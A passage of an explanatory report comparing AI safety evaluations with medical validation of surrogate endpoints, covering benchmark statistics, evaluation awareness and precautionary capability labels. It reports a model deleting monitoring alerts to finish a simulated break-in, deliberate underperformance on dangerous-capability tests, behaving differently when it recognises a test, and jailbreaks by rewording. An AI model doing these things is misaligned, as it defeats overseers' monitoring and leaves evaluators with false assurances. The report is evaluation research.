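The company must still test the product's safety in people, and it can use this route only if no other is available. It must also study the benefit in humans later if that becomes feasible and ethical, and tell patients that the evidence of efficacy comes only from animals.

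The FDA approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox in July 2018, based on studies in monkeys infected with mpox, a related virus. Mpox outbreaks in people then made human trials possible. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* describes a trial of 597 hospital patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their skin lesions healed in a median of 7 days on tecovirimat and 8 on placebo, and five patients died in each group. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports an international trial in which 83% of patients on the drug and 84% on placebo had recovered by day 29 (hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.74 to 1.31). *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* counts four placebo-controlled trials, none of which found a benefit.

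Tecovirimat might still work against smallpox, which is far deadlier than mpox. The animals in the lethal studies were dying of their infections, while few of the trial patients were. But the monkeys had the same virus as the patients, and the prediction that the drug would work in people still failed. The FDA had acknowledged in an earlier concept paper that many treatments that seemed effective in animals had not worked in humans.

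AI evaluators have weaker evidence than the tecovirimat researchers had. Under the Animal Rule, researchers observe the whole path from exposure to death, though in another species, while a study of AI-assisted biology covers only the laboratory work. Evaluators can still borrow the rule's safeguards by asking for a well-understood mechanism and agreement between several different proxies, and by stating next to each result that no outcome data support it.

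### How much a clean result can show

The rule of three limits how low a failure rate a test with no failures can establish. This matters when evaluators have no outcome data and may hope to treat such a test as good evidence of low risk. Kaur asks a related question about how far a clean result should change someone's mind.

Her calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the worrying one, it gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the test prompts. Under the acceptable one, it does so half as often. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ under the worrying hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the acceptable one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

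Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The new odds of the worrying hypothesis are its earlier odds multiplied by Λ. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 1,000, a clean result has a 59% chance under the worrying hypothesis and a 77% chance under the acceptable one, so Λ is 0.77. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now give the worrying one a probability of about 44%. Even if the acceptable hypothesis were that the model never fails, Λ would fall only to 0.59.

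When the failure rate p is small, the number of prompts n needed to shift the odds by a factor Λ is roughly −2 ln(Λ)/p, so n grows tenfold each time p falls tenfold.

| Worrying failure rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. A clean result on 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Reanalysing the same verdicts doesn't raise the ceiling, but a stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as failures might, because it makes failures more common.

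Kaur uses the calculation partly to defend benchmarks. A result with no failures on AdvBench cuts the odds that a model has a worrying failure rate of 1% by a factor of about fourteen. Even one failure in 520 prompts would lower those odds, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average.

Real benchmarks provide less evidence than this, because their authors often write many prompts from one template. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Even a benchmark large enough to show that a model almost never gives a dangerous answer would not show how many people each such answer hurts.

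### Validation that expires

By the time researchers have validated a benchmark against laboratory uplift, developers will have replaced the models tested. Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change to a product comes from the same population as past changes, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper. That is reasonable for small edits to a customer support assistant, but much harder to defend for a new generation of models that can run laboratory software or work unsupervised for days.

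A benchmark score can also lose its relevance as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, describes how developers had justified releases by pointing to what their models could not do. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%. Once a model passes such tests, its developer has to rely on safeguards instead, so even if the model's scores reflect its knowledge, they no longer settle whether it is safe to release.

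Medical validation can also fail to carry over to new patients or treatments, and *SurroPilot* (2026) describes software for studying the problem. Flu vaccines are a closer parallel to AI models because manufacturers change the strains most years. Regulators accept the update without a new trial that counts infections. Researchers estimate each winter how well the vaccine worked, and the estimates vary widely from year to year. This arrangement is tolerable because the vaccine works the same way each time, and a new type of vaccine has to go through its own trials. AI developers have no agreed rule for which changes make a model a new type.

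Checking again after each release does carry over to AI, at least for outcomes that appear quickly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested whether simulated use could forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models would misbehave after launch. It covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes, which helps guard against fitting the forecast to the result. They excluded business accounts, so the estimates best describe ordinary chat. Misbehaviour in a conversation is only an intermediate outcome, but unlike a benchmark score, it comes from real use.

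### When measuring changes the result

Developers see the benchmarks and can train towards them. A model can learn to refuse the wordings that appear in tests without becoming any safer in general. Kaur notes that published attacks have bypassed safety training by rewording a request in the past tense or translating it into another language.

Drug companies also aim at surrogates, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib. But a company can't adjust the molecule halfway through a trial, whereas an AI developer can keep training until the score improves. The extra training may break the link between the score and actual harm, even if researchers validated that link beforehand. Random audits like those Schultzberg proposes would help detect this, as would test sets that an independent body keeps secret.

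The harder problem is that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

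Those models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show that they think about tests unprompted. Other evidence suggests that some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it had recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

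A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognition and behaviour change as separate questions. The most direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it.

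Patients can respond to being measured too. Blood pressure often rises in the clinic because people are nervous around doctors, and some patients take their pills more faithfully just before an appointment. Doctors therefore send patients home with a monitor that records their blood pressure over 24 hours of ordinary life. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators measure the same behaviour under test-like and realistic conditions and report the difference.

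Realistic conditions are hard to create. In one technique, researchers take a real conversation, delete the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, but how much a conversation looked like a test still depended on which company's model had written the original replies.

The difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use affects some safety claims more than others. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often it misbehaves is less reliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, when the developer's limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25%, and the model has passed a test it should have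 failed. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would scheme less in all of them.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can read a safety report and look for whatever the evaluators missed, which a disease cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts.

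Barnett and Thiergart accept that the problem is smaller for misuse, because evaluators only need to find the dangerous abilities that human attackers could find. To do that, they have to be better than the attackers at drawing out those abilities. Testing versions of the model that have no safety training can give evaluators an advantage, but they lose it if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government.

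Some diseases adapt to treatment. Bacteria evolve resistance, for example, so laboratories keep testing old antibiotics against samples from current patients. But bacteria evolve without intent, while people who attack AI systems choose their targets and can share a successful trick within hours.

Prescription drug abuse is a closer parallel. In 2010 the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin changed the tablets to make them harder to crush and inject. Resistance to crushing was a plausible surrogate for less abuse, and abuse of OxyContin did fall. But many users switched to heroin, and heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where OxyContin abuse had been most common. A safeguard on one AI model could similarly send attackers to one without safeguards, and the first model's refusal rate would show only the improvement.

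Evaluators can adapt too, and Kaur's calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a skilled team trying to get dangerous help from a model would succeed with 90% of truly dangerous models and wrongly report success with 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would instead wrongly report success with 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15 and the odds fall by only a third. The numbers are invented, but they show that interpreting a failed attack also requires knowing how often the team would report success with acceptable models.

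To learn how often its testers would find a dangerous ability, the team needs a positive control, a model known to have that ability. Moxifloxacin has this role in a thorough QT study. Kaur reports that developers often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Using positive controls and reporting the results is probably the easiest practice for AI evaluators to copy from drug regulators. It wouldn't show how a team compares with attackers who have years to work on a model.

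### Users and defences

A drug trial estimates the effect on one patient, and for most drugs that effect doesn't depend on how many other people take the drug. The harm from an AI system depends heavily on how many people use it, who they are, and what obstacles they face. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the actual harm. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100,000 and receives 100 million requests a day, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If the rate halves while use doubles, that number stays the same.

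Test prompts also differ from the messages people send to chatbots. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. That alone doesn't discredit the benchmarks, because attackers may write more like benchmark authors than like ordinary users. No large public collection of real attack messages exists to test this, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

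Medicine has long dealt with effects that depend on how many people receive a treatment and on what else they are exposed to. Vaccines protect people who never receive them, and terfenadine's danger depended on what else a patient was taking. Regulators estimate the risk for each kind of patient, then multiply it by the expected number of those patients. AI evaluators can do the same, but they have to update the figures more often. If DNA suppliers tighten their checks on orders, the harm that a given model could do falls while its benchmark score stays the same. The score still measures the model's knowledge as accurately as before, but the old method of converting it to harm now gives too high an estimate.

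### Which lessons need observed outcomes

Many of medicine's rules concern how to design and report a study, and evaluators can follow these without any outcome data. They can name the harm, the users and the comparison group in advance. They can randomise people's access to a model to estimate its effect, instead of relying on a ranking of models. They can also look for harms that their measure would miss, such as those caused by refusals, and report how large a risk could remain despite a clean result.

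Converting a score into an amount of harm requires outcome data, as do the trial-level R squared, the surrogate threshold effect and IQWiG's cut-offs. Without such data, risk models such as SaferAI's have to rely on expert judgement. For an engineered epidemic, no statistical method can currently show that the risk is below a given level when a benchmark score is below some threshold.

Intermediate outcomes, such as success in a laboratory, can weaken the case for a benchmark more easily than they can establish it. If a virology score doesn't predict who finishes the laboratory work, there is much less reason to think it predicts attacks that depend on that work. But a score that does predict laboratory success may still not predict attacks, because the later steps remain untested.

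Bad medical advice and fraud are common enough to count, so researchers can apply the full method for validating surrogates to them, including the trial-level analysis. This might show which kinds of benchmark tend to predict harm. But how well a benchmark predicts harm from medical advice would be weak evidence of how well it predicts biological attacks.

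## What should be decided on a harm measure that has not been validated?

Developers have to decide whether to release a finished model, and with what safeguards, long before anyone has validated the tests for harm. They therefore rely on benchmark scores and expert opinion, and researchers disagree about what to do with such weak evidence.

### Acting on the scores now

SecureBio thinks evaluations are good enough to act on. It argues that critics who want to wait for better evidence rarely consider the harm that waiting could do. Uplift studies can't keep pace with new releases, so a rule that required them would leave most models unjudged. Clearing a dangerous model could also lead to an epidemic, which is far worse than the inconvenience to users of treating a harmless model as dangerous. SecureBio thinks a missed danger in drug approval does limited harm, and concludes that AI evaluators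 must act with less certainty than drug regulators do.

The contrast with drugs is mostly fair. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it, whereas a pathogen made with an AI system's help would spread to people who had never used the system. But the argument that missing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a harmless one doesn't depend on any score. It could justify restricting every new model, even if the benchmark were useless for telling dangerous models from harmless ones. To justify acting on a particular score, one also has to believe that dangerous models are more likely than harmless ones to get it.

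### Asking for realistic studies first

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) think, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, that determining whether a model increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One had no comparison with the internet, two found no significant uplift, and in the fourth Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full statistics. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

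They want studies with clear controls and realistic conditions, covering every step from the idea of an attack to the release of a pathogen. They also want more attention to specialised biology models and less to general chatbots. In the meantime they advise against policies that rely on less rigorous tests, though they say that dismissing the risk altogether would be "irresponsible". Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models.

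The 2025 laboratory trial met part of this demand, but it was too small to rule out substantial uplift, so developers still had to choose under uncertainty. A realistic study settles a decision only if it is large enough and someone has said in advance which result would change the decision. Anyone who insisted on evidence for the whole chain would never act before an attack, because no experiment can cover the last steps.

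### When a low score can clear a model

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, ask when a developer may treat a poor test result as evidence of safety. Their condition is that success at the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous task:

can do the dangerous task ⇒ can do the test

If that holds, a model that can't pass the test can't do the dangerous task either. The test doesn't have to be sufficient, so a model may pass it and still be harmless. The condition fails if there is another way to do the dangerous task. Interferon gamma is a medical example of this failure.

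OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simulated break-in that shows how the condition can fail. The model had to retrieve a secret from a computer network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, and the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that the designers had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and retrieved the secret. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model never completed the exercise, and the published result is a fail.

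The model could steal a secret from any monitored network with a similar leak, though someone who saw only that result might conclude that it couldn't. The designers meant to test whether the model could evade the alarms, but it doesn't need to if it can erase them afterwards.

A low score is also uninformative if the evaluators failed to draw out what the model can do. Apollo Research tested the same model for deception and found that it sometimes deliberately did worse on biology or chemistry questions. In some cases the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

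Barnett and Thiergart therefore want developers to publish and justify every assumption behind a claim of safety, and outside experts to review the justifications. They think development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also think the necessity condition might be defensible for misuse by people, but they see no way yet to defend it for AI systems that act on their own, which might find routes to harm that no human would think of.

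Predicting the next model's abilities requires further assumptions, including that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability. In their companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can at most mark the latest point at which developers must act. They believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule could halt a good deal of development. Whether halting it is reasonable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, which the tests don't establish.

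### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

OpenAI's safety rules include a capability level called "High", which a model reaches in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 the company applied the label to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses a computer by itself. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges there was no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Earlier models had been "on the cusp", and OpenAI thought a series of small gains could together reach the threshold.

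| Measure | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory instructions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Questions on tacit knowledge | Above 63%, the score of a strong PhD scientist | Below the experts' consensus score (80%) |
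| Ten very hard biology questions chosen by SecureBio | 4 correct | The earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 |
| Tasks set by seven invited experts | Average success about 7.7 out of 10 | None |

No single result justified the label. The improvement over earlier models appeared mainly in the test on laboratory instructions and in SecureBio's questions, which rewarded searching through many publications. The invited experts thought the system would help graduate students most. They expected novices to still need laboratory skills, and they warned that its errors could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months. Since OpenAI's definition concerns novices, the experts' assessment counted against the label.

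OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the report on a model released the next month, repeats the classification in nearly the same words. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without proof that it had reached that level. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It assigned a benchmark to each of these skills, and this time it openly based its decision on necessity, treating high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. A model that scores low on one can avoid the High label, while a model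 that scores high on all three receives it because OpenAI can no longer rule out the danger.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on its predecessor most in the benchmark of simulated networks, where it completed 12 of the 15 break-ins, compared with 8. One success in 16 attempts counted as completing an exercise, a generous rule that suits a test meant to rule out danger. The model only matched its predecessor on hacking competitions and did slightly better at exploiting web applications (90% against 87%). The outside firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks. A company that wanted proof of danger before acting could have cited Irregular's result and withheld the label.

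Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026). This comparison does not establish that the model reached the threshold. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier the same month, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1.

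Anthropic's decision on CB-2 relied mainly on expert testers, who found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after reading only their abstracts, and made scientific errors that non-expert users missed. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce experts and so had not crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, notes how much that judgement depended on tests involving people.

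A model could also contribute to harm without reaching CB-2, because Anthropic's definition may require it to replace experts. A model can help a team that already has experts without replacing any of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, placed the related model Mythos 5 below CB-2 but judged that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the broader biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5, even though it had judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2.

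Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, and judged it to be below CB-2 because more capable models were. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It is reasonable on average to infer that a weaker model is below a threshold because stronger models are, but this assumes that models rank in the same order on every ability that matters.

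A precautionary label also changes which measures matter. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that OpenAI was, for the first time, relying on its safeguards and not only on a lack of dangerous ability. The safeguards include an automated monitor that reads conversations about biology. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. The other 35% gives some idea of the burden that caution places on legitimate users, although the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

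### Two medical precedents

These precautionary labels resemble the thorough QT study, in which uncertainty also counts against the product. But drug regulators could set their threshold using drugs already known to be dangerous. OpenAI had no collection of AI models known to have enabled severe attacks, so it based its cyber thresholds on the skills that past attackers had needed.

Regulators can also lift a drug's restrictions, as they did for ranolazine after a large trial. By contrast, Anthropic has carried the CB-1 label from one Claude model to the next by comparing them, and is still unsure whether any of them warrants it. A precautionary label can become permanent without anyone testing it if nobody says what evidence would justify removing it.

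Releasing a model because it appears to be below a threshold is closer to accelerated approval, but accelerated approval comes with a confirmatory trial. An equivalent for CB-2 would be a randomised study of expert teams, with a deadline and an agreed result that would lead the developer to restrict the model. The developer could quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but could not withdraw one whose weights people have already downloaded.

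### When a weak surrogate is worth acting on

Suppose that 1 new model in 100 is dangerous. Without extra safeguards, a dangerous model causes an average of $10 billion of damage over two years of use, and a harmless one causes none. The safeguards cost $100 million over the two years, mostly in blocked research, and prevent half the damage. They are worth adding if the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies:

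p × $5 billion > $100 million, so p > 2%

With no test, p is 1%, and the developer should not add the safeguards. Suppose that a benchmark gives a high score to 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless ones score high. The chance that a model is dangerous is therefore 2.9% if it scores high (90 in 3,060) and 0.14% if it scores low (10 in 6,940), so the developer should add the safeguards only if the model scores high.

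| Policy | Safeguards, per model | Damage, per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Always add them | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| Add them after a high score | $31 million | $55 million | $86 million |

Restricting the models that score high gives the lowest expected loss, even though 97% of them are harmless. For this to hold, high scores only have to be about twice as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. Medical validation would also require the benchmark to predict how much damage a model will do. If 60% of harmless models scored high, a high score would imply a 1.5% chance of danger, which is too low to justify the safeguards. If every new model scored high, the benchmark could not help decide which ones to restrict.

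The calculation also shows that the necessity condition matters more when the possible damage is larger. If the condition held exactly, no dangerous model would score low, but in the example one in ten does. If the damage were ten times larger, safeguards would be justified whenever the probability that a model is dangerous exceeded 0.2%. A model with a low score would still fall below that threshold, at 0.14%. But if poor testing let half of the dangerous models score low, the probability after a low score would be 0.7%, and the developer should add safeguards to every model.

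Acting on a weak surrogate is a mistake if the precaution itself does too much harm, as encainide did. If the safeguards in the example cost $200 million, perhaps because they delayed vaccine research, they would be justified only if the chance of danger were at least 4%, so a high score would no longer be enough.

SecureBio's urgency and Peppin and colleagues' demand for better studies are compatible here. Suppose the developer adds safeguards as soon as a model scores high and commissions a year-long uplift study for $8 million, the earlier estimate for a trial with 320 people per group. If the study showed conclusively whether the model was harmless, the developer could lift the safeguards from harmless models for the second year, saving about $49 million per high-scoring model on average. No real study would be that conclusive, but one that correctly cleared only a third of the harmless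 models would still save about $16 million, twice its cost.
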